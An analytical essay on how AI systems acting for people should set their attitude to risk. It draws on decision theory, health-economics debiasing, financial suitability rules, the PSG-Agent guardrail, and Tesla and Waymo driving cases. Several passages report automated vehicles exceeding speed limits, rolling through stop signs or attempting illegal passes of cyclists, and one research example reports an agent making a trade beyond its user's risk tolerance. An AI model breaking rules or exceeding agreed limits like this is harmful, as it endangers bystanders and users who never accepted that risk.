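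In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues that if we know which risks a person is willing to take, we should choose for them as they would. If we don't know, we should by default assume they have the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat relieves a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice does nothing for the moderate pain of a spasm but reduces the pain of a pulled muscle to mild. Suppose the pain levels are 0 for relief, 2 for mild, 4 for moderate and 5 for intense. Heat then averages 2.5 and ice averages 3, so a risk-neutral person would use heat. With $r(p) = p^2$, heat counts as 3.75 and ice as 3.5, so a cautious person would use ice. Buchak thinks you may choose either for yourself but should choose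 ice for an acquaintance whose attitude to risk you don't know. If a pulled muscle is very unlikely, however, you should use heat.

Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose favorite flavor you don't know. It makes sense to buy chocolate if most people like it, but the fact that most people would risk the heat does not make it acceptable to impose that risk on someone who might not. Her reason is that bad results need more justification than good ones. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor excuse to offer someone in intense pain. Missed benefits also need some justification, so she doesn't recommend looking only at the worst case, or letting someone who never leaves home for fear of a car crash set the standard.

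Her rule would make an AI system fairly cautious by default. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule treats losing something as much worse than missing a gain of the same size, and so assumes the caution it is supposed to justify. A client whose adviser was too timid has also lost something, the chance of a higher income. Buchak also gives no exact boundary between reasonable and excessive caution, so a developer would have to draw one before using the rule.

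*Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (Hecht 2021) defends taking extra risk for someone in certain cases, even when the gamble is worse on average. This is easiest to justify for a vulnerable person who has only bad options, since a long shot may be their only chance of a decent life. Others argue that vulnerable people need more protection from risk because they have little to fall back on. Both views are plausible, and an agent managing a poor family's money would act very differently depending on which one it followed.

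### Taking risks for many people at once

Buchak (2026) presents a common framework for choices under risk and choices about fairness. In her view, a society should give extra weight to the people who end up worse off, just as a cautious person gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

This connection shows that the argument from repetition is incomplete. Suppose an AI system advises 1,000 strangers with sore shoulders, half of whom have pulled muscles. If it recommends heat, about 500 people feel relief and 500 are in intense pain, for a total of 2,500 on the scale above. If it recommends ice, the total is 3,000. Repetition makes these totals almost certain, so a designer who cares only about minimizing the total will choose heat. But the 500 people in intense pain gain nothing from the others' relief, so a designer who gives priority to those worst off can still choose ice.

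Repetition therefore removes the uncertainty about how much harm a policy will cause, but not about who will suffer it. This hardly matters in the rescue case, because each victim either lives or dies, so saving more people means fewer suffer the worst outcome. Many ordinary uses of AI, such as financial advice or medical triage, are more like the sore-shoulders case.

Respecting everyone's attitude at once can also produce odd results. Suppose Ann is cautious, Ben likes risk, and a system has to choose between two plans whose payoffs depend on a coin:

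| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann 40, Ben 80 | Ann 40, Ben 10 |
| Second | Ann 80, Ben 46 | Ann 10, Ben 46 |

The first plan gives Ann 40 for certain and Ben an even chance of 80 or 10. The second gives Ann the gamble and Ben 46 for certain. Both prefer the first plan, because Ann would rather have a certain 40 than the gamble, and Ben would rather have the gamble than a certain 46. But however the coin lands, one person gets the same gamble payoff under either plan, while the other gets 46 under the second plan and only 40 under the first. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports that several philosophers have proved general versions of this conflict. A system that always follows unanimous preferences will sometimes choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse.

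Buchak's approach also has trouble with group choices. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that it recommends some choices that everyone affected would reject, and others that guarantee a worse distribution. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman 2025) rejects her assumption that people designing a fair society should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. These criticisms apply more to her theory of fairness than to her advice about choosing for a single stranger, which could be right even if the theory is wrong.

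### People who never accepted the risk

A courier who runs amber lights may accept the danger in return for the extra pay from faster deliveries. A pedestrian at the crossing faces the danger without being paid or asked for consent. If a company trains a delivery vehicle on that courier's driving, the vehicle will expose pedestrians to the same risk, still without their consent.

Bystanders can't veto every risk, however, because every car journey puts someone else in a little danger. A research project described by Stockholm University examines how rights should deal with this problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick raised in 1974. A right against any risk of harm would forbid nearly everything, but if people have a right only against harm itself, a reckless driver who hits nobody has wronged nobody. The project proposes that the strength of a person's right should depend partly on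 their own attitude to risk, as evidence of how much they value what the right protects.

A car could hardly apply this proposal on the road, since it can't find out how each pedestrian feels about risk. Tobey Scharding also thinks respecting every individual's attitude is unworkable, and proposes that a public risk is justified if someone with the population's average attitude would accept it. Buchak's default would be stricter, because it would use the attitude of the most cautious reasonable bystander. British safety limits already reflect some of this concern by being stricter for the public than for workers.

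A cautious default helps less when every option endangers somebody. In the lane-change case, staying gives the person at the roadside a 0.3% chance of death, and changing lanes gives each person in the other car a 0.1% chance. One rule is to choose the option whose largest risk to any individual is lowest, which favors changing lanes. Risk neutrality, which compares expected deaths, also favors changing lanes here. The two rules would disagree if the other car held four people, because the expected number of deaths would then be 0.004 for changing lanes and 0.003 for staying, while each person in the car would still face a 0.1% risk.

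In a broader test that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, Sven Ove Hansson suggests that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People accept danger from other drivers partly because they also drive, or benefit from deliveries and ambulances. An AI system that makes its owner's journeys faster and everyone else's more dangerous would fail this test, even if the owner's appetite for risk was reasonable. The bystander argument therefore supports limiting the risk a system may impose on others, while allowing users' attitudes to risk to differ within that limit.

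### Delegating to an imperfect match

Choosing the right attitude to risk would be of little use if an AI system had to match it perfectly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when it is rational to hand decisions to an agent whose values differ from one's own. People often do this, as when they pay advisers whose fees they dislike or see doctors who spend less time with them than they would like.

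Herrmann and colleagues find that it depends on how much one hands over. Suppose first that the agent has exactly your values. To let it make any decision at all, you must trust its estimates completely. Whenever you learn that it expects some quantity $X$ to be at least $t$, you must expect that too:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\right] \ge t,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is your expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's. If its values might differ from yours, the condition is harder still to satisfy. Once you learned what the agent believes and wants, you would have to agree with its preference between any two options. Few people could truthfully say that about an AI system, or about their accountant.

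Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it gains her 2 on average, so she always does. Bob can first rule out one of the values that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her values, this information would raise her average gain to 2.33. But Bob is equally likely to overvalue opening the box by 4, relative to Alice, or undervalue it by 3. His choices would then gain her only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. If his bias were less than 1 upward or 1.5 downward, he would make the same choices she would with his information, so a small difference in values can be harmless.

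Access to better options can matter as much as information. In another example, Alice and Bob think alike, but she can choose among three kinds of box, while he can choose among those three and two more that contain only gains. Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9, so she would do better to delegate to him even for a fee of 1. But an agent with wider access, such as the ability to borrow money or trade overnight, can also lose more than its user could.

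Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximize expected utility, so their theorems don't cover an agent that judges by CVaR. The same kind of comparison still works for the dispatcher. Suppose nine in ten incidents on the second route happen during the 5% of trips made in bad weather, and only the AI system can forecast the weather. A risk-neutral firm without forecasts takes the second route every time and loses 8 minutes per trip on average. A system that judges by the worst 10% of outcomes is more cautious than the firm. It takes the sure delay in bad weather and the second route otherwise, and loses only

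$$0.05 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 800 = 1.3 \text{ minutes}.$$

The firm should therefore delegate, even though it disagrees with the system about risk. But a system that judges by the worst 5% would avoid the second route even in good weather. It would lose 10 minutes on every trip, and the firm would do better without it. How closely the system's attitude to risk must match the firm's depends on the routes and forecasts, and the firm can find out by testing the system on them.

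This comparison counts only the firm's gains and losses. A bolder system might save the firm time on average while putting cyclists in more danger, and the firm's calculation would still favor delegating. To protect the cyclists, someone would have to include their losses in the calculation or limit the risk the system may impose on them.

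## Correcting or capping an inferred attitude

A firm that thinks its dispatcher is too cautious may still want to use some of what the dispatcher's choices reveal. It can correct the inferred risk attitude before the system uses it, or leave the attitude unchanged and forbid actions that carry too much risk. Health economists have developed the first method in the most detail, while engineers and financial regulators have more experience with the second.

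### Removing bias from measured preferences

Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments contradict one another. Ideally, an interviewer would have gone back over the answers with the patient. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes correcting the answers by calculation when nobody can do this.

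They assume that people choose roughly as prospect theory describes but ought to choose by expected utility. Take an option that gives a good outcome $x$ with probability $p$ and a bad outcome $y$ otherwise. If the person compares both with a reference point $r$ that lies between them, the option is worth

$$u(r) + w^+(p)\,[u(x)-u(r)] - \lambda\, w^-(1-p)\,[u(r)-u(y)].$$

Here $u$ is how much the person values an outcome, $w^+$ and $w^-$ distort the probabilities of gains and losses, and $\lambda$ is the extra weight on losses. An analyst estimates these from the person's choices or borrows typical values. The analyst then keeps $u$, replaces the distorted probabilities with the real ones and sets $\lambda$ to 1. The reference point cancels out, which leaves ordinary expected utility:

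$$p\,u(x) + (1-p)\,u(y).$$

To apply this to the dispatcher, we need a weighting function. Tversky and Kahneman's is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\left(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

and their typical value of $\gamma$ for losses is 0.69. A 1% chance then counts as about 4%. If every minute of delay matters equally and the dispatcher compares each trip with having no delay, the second route feels like a loss of 32 minutes, so the dispatcher takes the sure 10. The extra weight on losses makes no difference, because both routes involve only losses. At the true probability the second route costs 8 minutes, and the corrected system takes it.

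Loss aversion does matter if the dispatcher has come to see a 10-minute delay as normal, because the second route then offers a 99% chance of gaining 10 minutes and a 1% chance of losing 790. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the possible loss weighs nearly eight times as much as the possible gain. After correction, the expected gain is 9.9 minutes and the expected loss is 7.9, so the second route is again better by 2 minutes. The corrected choice no longer depends on what the dispatcher is used to, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

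Correction can also make a system more cautious. The same function shrinks a 50% chance to about 45%, so this dispatcher treats an even chance of losing 800 minutes like a sure loss of 363. The dispatcher would therefore take that gamble to avoid a sure delay of 380 minutes, while the corrected system would accept the delay.

The evidence for the method is that it reconciles conflicting answers. People usually look more cautious when they state the odds that would make a gamble as good as a sure outcome than when they state the sure outcome that would be as good as a gamble. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the correction removed this discrepancy. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, then used five methods to measure how 65 economics students valued two hypothetical states of health. Prospect theory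 explained the answers better than expected utility did when one option was certain, but not when both were risky. A designer who can still question the operator might therefore avoid much of the correction by asking only about pairs of gambles. The dispatcher's records always include a sure delay, so they are the kind that most needs correcting.

Typical values can also be wrong for a particular person. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* reports that the vast majority of its participants judged outcomes by what they would end up with, even when the outcomes were described as losses. Correcting for loss aversion in these people would adjust for a bias they don't have.

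A correction can also contradict what someone plainly said. In one standard question, a patient states what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be exactly as good as living with an illness. Suppose the answer is 90%. If death is worth 0 and full health 1, an analyst who assumes expected utility values life with the illness at 0.90. The formula that Bleichrodt and colleagues derive from prospect theory gives

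$$\frac{w^+(0.9)}{w^+(0.9) + \lambda\, w^-(0.1)} = \frac{0.71}{0.71 + 2.25 \times 0.17} \approx 0.65.$$

An operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death now looks better than living with the illness, so the doctor would operate on a patient who had said they needed at least a 90% chance of full health.

### Whether there is an unbiased preference to find

The doctor might say that the patient would have wanted the operation after thinking more clearly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that this claim has any basis and question what error the patient has made. The survey states the odds, and someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will give that figure if asked. People's choices look as if they had calculated expected utility with the wrong probabilities, but hardly anyone chooses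 by making that calculation.

Making someone's choices consistent doesn't reveal what they wanted all along. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the usual two answers to Allais's puzzle, which together violated his own theory. He then reversed the second, though reversing the first would have satisfied the theory equally well. He decided which to reverse by imagining a third choice, between sure money and a gamble. He found that he preferred the sure money and changed his second answer to match. Infante and his co-authors see nothing wrong with this, but see no reason to think it led to the uniquely correct answer.

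The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that some cases are clear enough without imagining a perfectly rational self inside the person. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets eating cake, we can say that he really prefers fruit. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answers that Joe may care more about pleasure in the cafeteria and more about his waistline in front of a mirror, and nothing shows that the Joe at the mirror is right. Similarly, a dispatcher could regret the fast route on the day of an incident and the slow one after a month of needless delays. Hausman does not defend the health economists' formula, which he calls "question-begging".

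Its inventors defend it more modestly, admitting that true underlying preferences may not exist but saying that somebody still has to decide, often on the basis of "quick and dirty data". They also blame the inconsistencies on survey methods, not on irrational patients. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, argues that the method makes most sense if the decision maker openly takes responsibility for it. A health service can fit patients' answers to its own standard of consistency without claiming that the patients made mistakes. Citizens can reasonably expect a public body to justify its decisions consistently, even though they are free to make their own choices one at a time.

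Under this interpretation, a firm would say that its system treats a 1% chance as 1%, without pretending that the dispatcher secretly wanted this. That is more honest, but it makes the correction a partial override. This approach suits a firm's own delivery vehicles better than a personal assistant that is supposed to represent its user.

Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, sees a problem with correcting people's risk attitudes even if prospect theory describes people correctly and expected utility theory is the right standard. Removing every distortion leaves a person risk neutral about whatever they value, which expected utility theory doesn't require. Her example is Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally but would rather have 47 for certain than an even chance of 100 or none. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, values cookies in the same way but takes the gamble. Both can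 satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory, so making Cookie Monster gamble would not serve his goals better than his own choice does. Institutions often impose risk neutrality anyway. Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, notes that cost-effectiveness studies of medical treatments have traditionally ignored the population's attitudes to risk.

She prefers the milder correction of finding the expected utility model closest to the person's actual choices. Such a model could match a dispatcher who treats the second route as a loss of 32 minutes by counting an 800-minute incident as 3,200 minutes of ordinary delay. The system would then keep taking the sure delay. But no such model can match all the choices of someone who really does distort probabilities, so the analyst has to decide which choices matter most.

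### Correcting beliefs and correcting attitudes

Critics of corrected preferences accept some corrections. Infante and colleagues give the example of households that overpay for energy because the tariffs are confusing. The suppliers all sell the same product, so anyone can rank their prices without knowing the customer's preferences.

We can also check a belief about incidents against external evidence. If the dispatcher thinks the chance of an incident is 3% and a reliable log shows 1%, the dispatcher has their own reason to accept the lower figure, since a wrong estimate makes it harder to get what they want. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin propose inferring people's beliefs from their bets, comparing those beliefs with observed frequencies, and working out what people would have chosen if their beliefs had been accurate.

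Nobody can tell from a log that 10 minutes is too long to spend avoiding a 1% chance of an incident. Thoma compares correcting this kind of attitude to pointlessly forcing a traveler to take the right-hand road when the left-hand one leads to the same place equally well.

Correcting a belief can also go wrong if the log doesn't describe the trips the operator faced. Suppose incidents happen on 1% of all trips but 3% of night trips. A night dispatcher who believes the chance is 3% is right, and a system that "corrects" this to 1% will take the second route at night, when it is a bad bet. A short log can also mislead, since 100 trips at a true rate of 1% have a 37% chance of having no incidents.

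Probability weighting is harder to classify because, as Clatterbuck and colleagues note, it can be difficult to distinguish from simple errors about probability. A designer could show the dispatcher the true odds, let them choose again, and correct only the caution that they give up. This requires an interview, but it gives the dispatcher some say in what counts as an error.

### Limiting the probability of harm

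A cap avoids the question of what the operator really wants. The system chooses whichever action $a$ scores best on the operator's inferred preferences $V$, but only from actions whose probability of harm is at most $\delta$:

$$\max_a V(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \delta.$$

If the limit on incidents, $\delta$, is 0.5%, it rules out the dispatcher's second route, which has a 1% risk. The system chooses the certain delay even if the operator is risk neutral, enjoys risk or is desperate to arrive on time. Someone still has to choose $\delta$, and regulators' limits for workplaces and aircraft show how much that choice can depend on past practice.

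In 2023 Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues applied the idea to self-driving cars, publishing a path-planning algorithm that combines five ethical principles, including a maximum acceptable risk. The others include reducing the total risk and giving priority to whoever is worst off. A car needs principles like these to choose among the paths that the cap permits.

A cap can waste a lot of time without anyone noticing. Over 100 trips, the firm loses 1,000 minutes on the first route and 800 on the second, so it gives up an extra 200 minutes to avoid one incident. That may be reasonable. But if the sure delay on the first route were 60 minutes per trip, the firm would give up an extra 5,200 minutes, and the cap would still forbid the second route. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore also work out how much is lost by obeying it.

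Capping the probability of harm also doesn't account for its severity. A route with a 0.4% chance of an 8,000-minute disaster would pass, although its expected loss is 32 minutes. A cautious operator's preferences would rule it out anyway, but a bold operator's might not. A limit on CVaR works better because it accounts for severity. The average over the worst 5% of trips is 160 minutes on the second route and 640 on the disaster route, so a limit of 200 would allow the second route and forbid the disaster route.

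The result also depends on what the cap covers. If the designer applies it to each part of a trip, the system can divide the second route into two legs with a risk of about 0.5% each, and both will pass. If the designer applies it to the average risk across trips, the firm can send half its vehicles down the second route, where drivers still face the full 1%. Even a limit of 0.5% on every trip allows a 63% chance of at least one incident in 200 trips. A software agent that completes a task in hundreds of small steps could stay within its limit at every step and still be likely to cause harm.

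Sometimes no action satisfies the cap. A car that is already skidding may have no safe path, so it needs a second rule, such as choosing the least dangerous one. A cap also depends on accurate risk estimates. If the system puts the chance of an incident at 0.4% when it is 1%, the vehicle takes the second route even though the risk exceeds the cap. Nor can a cap correct excessive caution. If a dispatcher waited unnecessarily for years, a system that learned from those decisions would do the same.

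### Willingness and capacity in financial advice

Financial regulators have long separated the risk that clients are willing to take from the loss they can afford. European Union rules require advisers to consider both. Suppose a client has \$100,000 and will need \$80,000 of it next year to buy a house. If the adviser plans for shares to lose half their value, the largest share of the portfolio, $s$, that the client can afford to put in them satisfies

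$$0.5 \times s \times 100{,}000 = 20{,}000,$$

so the limit is 40%. A client who wants 60% gets 40%, and one who wants 20% keeps 20%.

This works like a cap, but the limit comes from the client's circumstances. Two people with identical attitudes can have different limits because one has a secure pension. The calculation is only as reliable as its assumption about how far shares might fall. The client's capacity can also shrink quickly if they lose their job in the same recession that causes the fall.

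Willingness to take risk is harder to measure. Britain's financial regulator reviewed 11 risk-profiling tools in 2011 and found weaknesses in nine. Suitability rules also leave advisers a lot of freedom, which may help explain why the adviser's identity mattered more than the client's characteristics in the Canadian portfolios.

Robo-advisers, which choose investments automatically, usually rely on questionnaires rather than clients' past trades. Wealthfront, an American firm, has described combining a score for willingness to take risk with one for capacity to bear it, and giving more weight to whichever is more cautious. This protects clients who overestimate their risk tolerance but lowers expected returns for those who underestimate it.

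Researchers have also designed robo-advisers that learn from clients' investments. Humoud Alsabah and colleagues (2021) model one that watches which portfolios a client chooses and asks for a new choice only when the information is worth the trouble. In their model, the adviser can outperform the client by correcting the client's mistakes. To do this in practice, it would have to separate the client's caution from the client's forecast. A standard formula for the best share of a portfolio to hold in stocks is

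$$s = \frac{m}{A\sigma^2},$$

where $m$ is the return the client expects above a safe investment, $\sigma$ is the volatility of stocks and $A$ is the client's aversion to risk.

Suppose a client holds 60% in stocks and volatility is 16%. If the adviser assumes that the client expects an extra return of 4%, it calculates that $A$ is about 2.6 and leaves the portfolio alone. But if the client expects 6%, $A$ is about 3.9. At the adviser's own forecast of 4%, someone that cautious should hold only 40% in stocks. The adviser has mistaken the client's optimism for risk tolerance and left an extra fifth of their savings in stocks. Asking the client what return they expect would reveal much of the problem.

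### Settings and limits for each user

A designer can let users adjust how cautious a system is, within a permitted range. If the user's chosen or inferred setting is $\hat{a}$, the system uses

$$\min\left(\max(\hat{a},\, a_{\min}),\, a_{\max}\right),$$

which leaves settings inside the range alone and moves the others to the nearest limit. Suppose the setting is the share of worst outcomes that a dispatching system averages over, and the range runs from 20% to 100%. The system moves a dispatcher who judges by the worst 5% to 20%, where the second route counts as 40 minutes, and still takes the sure delay. A risk-neutral dispatcher is already inside the range at 100%, and the system takes the second route with its full 1% chance of an incident. Restricting users' settings therefore doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, and a designer who wants that needs a cap on harm as well.

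*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that supervises an agent built on a large language model and varies the limits themselves from one user to another. For example, it might let the agent suggest an over-the-counter painkiller to a healthy adult but not to someone on blood thinners. One component reads the user's chat history and builds a profile of things such as health, personality and current mood, with a confidence score for each entry. Another scores the risk of the user's request from 0 to 100, and can then allow the request, allow it with safeguards, refuse it and suggest an alternative, or simply refuse. Further components check the agent's plan, its use of tools, what it stores in memory and its final reply.

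For a user with profile $U$ and history $C$, the risk of an action $a$ is a weighted sum over several categories of harm:

$$R(a \mid U, C) = \sum_d w_d\, r_d(a \mid U, C).$$

A sum like this can be low even when one kind of risk is severe. With five equally weighted categories, an action that scores the maximum of 1 in one category and 0 in the rest has a total risk of only 0.2. A separate limit for each category would catch it.

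The system doesn't simply adopt the user's appetite for risk. In one example, an agent first gives an impulsive investor conservative advice, then absorbs the investor's optimism over several conversations and makes an aggressive trade. The researchers say this trade exceeded the investor's risk tolerance, even though the investor's own messages encouraged it. They treat impulsiveness as a reason to protect the investor, as an adviser would treat a low capacity for loss. Some investors would later agree with that decision, while others would resent it.

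The researchers report that PSG-Agent clearly outperformed two guardrails that treat all users alike, on a benchmark of about 2,900 cases. They wrote 132 of these by hand and used GPT-4o to generate more. They also used it to discard cases with unreasonable decisions and to write chat histories that matched the profiles. Four experts reviewed 200 cases and rated the decision quality as high in 86% of them. It is probably harder to infer a profile from real chat histories than from ones written to reveal it. For example, the agent might refuse ordinary requests from someone who had asked about blood thinners for a parent, and the user couldn't see why. Showing users their profiles and letting them fix mistakes would help, but an impulsive investor could then edit the profile until the agent approved the trade.

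## Cars that copy human drivers

Carmakers have already had to decide how much human risk-taking to build into their vehicles. Tesla lets owners choose a driving style, and its cars have broken traffic laws in some of those styles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sets one style for its whole fleet and had made it noticeably bolder by 2025.

### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020 Tesla sent a small group of owners an early version of its Full Self-Driving software, which steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary streets while the driver supervises. It included a "rolling stop" function for all-way stops, where every driver has to stop. Many American drivers only slow down at these when nobody else is around, and the function let the car do the same. By early 2022 the function was part of a profile called "Assertive", in which the car also followed others more closely and changed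 lanes more often, according to CarExpert.

Tesla's engineers allowed rolling stops only under narrow conditions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists seven. The owner had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph, about jogging pace. Visibility had to be good, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

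This was closer to adjusting a human habit than to copying it. At 5.6 mph a car needs only about half a meter to stop once the brakes are on, so the main danger is that it fails to detect someone. The conditions offer little protection against that, because a car that fails to detect a child will also register the junction as clear.

As with unstable landings, the danger can be too rare for one person to notice. If each rolling stop has a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting someone, a driver who makes five a day will almost certainly never hit anyone. But if all 53,822 cars with the software made five a day, they would hit about ten people a year.

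Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then agreed to recall all 53,822 cars by sending them an update that disabled the function. It knew of no related collisions or injuries. The recall report lists the share of cars with the defect as 100%, because the function was working as Tesla had designed it.

Problems at junctions continued after Tesla disabled the function. In February 2023 the company recalled 362,758 vehicles, and Fortune (2023) reported that the problems included incomplete stops and a failure to always follow speed limits. The next year, according to its release notes, Tesla replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained on millions of video clips. Engineers can switch off a function with seven written conditions, but they can't switch off behavior the network has learned from video in the same way. If most drivers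 in the clips roll through stop signs, the network will tend to do the same unless the engineers select clips of full stops or add a separate rule.

### Mad Max and the speed limit

In October 2025 Tesla introduced a faster driving profile called "Mad Max", after the films about violent road chases. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes five profiles. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, and Standard adjusts to the flow of traffic. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still and changes lanes even more often.

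Besides the profile, the software uses the posted limit, the speed of surrounding vehicles and past data from other Teslas to set the car's speed. Even a moderate setting therefore partly copies the risk that other drivers accept, and where most of them speed, a car that matches the flow will speed too. The car also keeps the chosen profile for the next trip, so an owner who selects Mad Max when late for a flight will still have it on the way to the supermarket unless they change it.

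Tesla reposted a description of its Mad Max driver assistance mode that recommended it to anyone running late. After reports on social media that cars using the mode could exceed the speed limit, the US regulator asked Tesla for information. Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, quotes the regulator's position that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Tesla takes the same view. In its release notes for a 2026 version, which the tracking site Tessie reproduces, Tesla still offers Mad Max and warns that the car's speed may differ from the limit.

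News reports often mention this inquiry alongside a much larger investigation into different problems, mainly cars that ran red lights or entered lanes going the wrong way. NHTSA opened the larger investigation on October 7, 2025, before the Mad Max inquiry, with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It covers about 2.9 million Teslas. The regulator had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. By December it had received 62 complaints from the public, up from 44, and it asked Tesla for detailed records in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The violations listed in that letter don't include speeding. Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still running, separately from another into crashes in poor visibility.

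Nobody sets a car to run red lights, so running one is best explained as a failure to perceive or respond to the signal. Better software could fix that without anyone changing how much risk they accept. But a car that speeds in Mad Max mode may be working as its owner and maker intended, and making it more capable wouldn't slow it down.

The difference also affects how well a human can supervise. In the larger investigation, the regulator is examining whether drivers get enough warning and time to intervene when the car does something unexpected. A driver has plenty of time to notice steady speeding, so it is more reasonable to hold them responsible for it. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* describes a driver in Colorado who still blamed the software after police caught the car speeding.

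Still, making the driver responsible does little to protect anyone else, because a pedestrian faces the same danger whether the owner or the company pays the fine. Tesla also decides which speeds the menu offers, so it helps determine a risk that the driver is held responsible for, as Uber did with its test car.

### European objections

European regulators disagree about whether a supervised system should be able to speed. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's software after 18 months of assessment, and by mid-June 2026 Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had approved it too. Newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026) reports that before using it, Belgian owners must pass a two-question quiz in which they confirm that they remain legally responsible for the car.

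Sweden objected to Tesla's Speed Offset setting, which lets the driver choose a margin above the speed limit. In a letter quoted by Claims Journal (2026), the Swedish Transport Administration warned that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine the law and the safety benefits of automation. According to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026), Sweden would vote for EU-wide approval only if Tesla removed the setting.

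The Dutch authority, RDW, defends its decision in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It ran more than 1,000 tests of its own and concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, partly because the car monitors the driver so strictly. Nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands with no incidents that RDW considers relevant. That is encouraging about common accidents but is little evidence about deaths. At roughly five road deaths per billion kilometers, about the Dutch average, one would expect only 0.1 deaths over that distance.

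The safety record also doesn't resolve Sweden's objection that a machine shouldn't break the law on request. A Belgian road safety group later tested the software around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and attempted illegal passes of cyclists (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). Such low limits mostly protect people outside the car, who had no say in its settings.

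### Speeding without a driver

When a driverless car speeds, there is no human driver to blame. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA, the American regulator, to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles. The evidence is thin so far, with three videos and four recorded incidents, none of which involved a crash.

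The regulator opened a file on October 9 but has not opened an investigation. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates that the regulator has until about January 21, 2027 to grant or deny the petition. Granting the petition would open a formal investigation, which could lead to a recall.

If the allegation is true, the fix depends on the cause. The cars may have failed to detect the signs or the start of the school's hours, which better maps or sensors would fix. Or they may have followed other traffic, which often speeds past schools too. In that case, Tesla would have to stop the cars from using other drivers' speed as a guide.

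### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo sets its cars' driving style, and passengers can't choose a bolder one. For years that style was extremely polite. If a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo let the human go first. One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car.

By late 2025, people in San Francisco were noticing a change in how Waymo's cars drove. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that accelerated quickly at junctions, changed lanes without signaling and moved off as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the front of the vehicle. Police in San Bruno stopped one after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue a notice of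 noncompliance to the company instead.

Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He also argued that road rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but shouldn't block the road behind a stopped delivery truck either. People go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. Waymo denies deliberately making its cars bend the rules, Bindley said in an interview for WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025).

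Going around the truck is a sensible human habit to copy, since the rule's author probably didn't intend drivers to wait behind it indefinitely. An unsignaled lane change has no such justification. A system that learns from human driving picks up both habits, and its developer has to separate them. One San Francisco driver told Bindley that she rolls through stop signs when it's safe, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when that is. A car that copies her habit may lack the judgment it depends on. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

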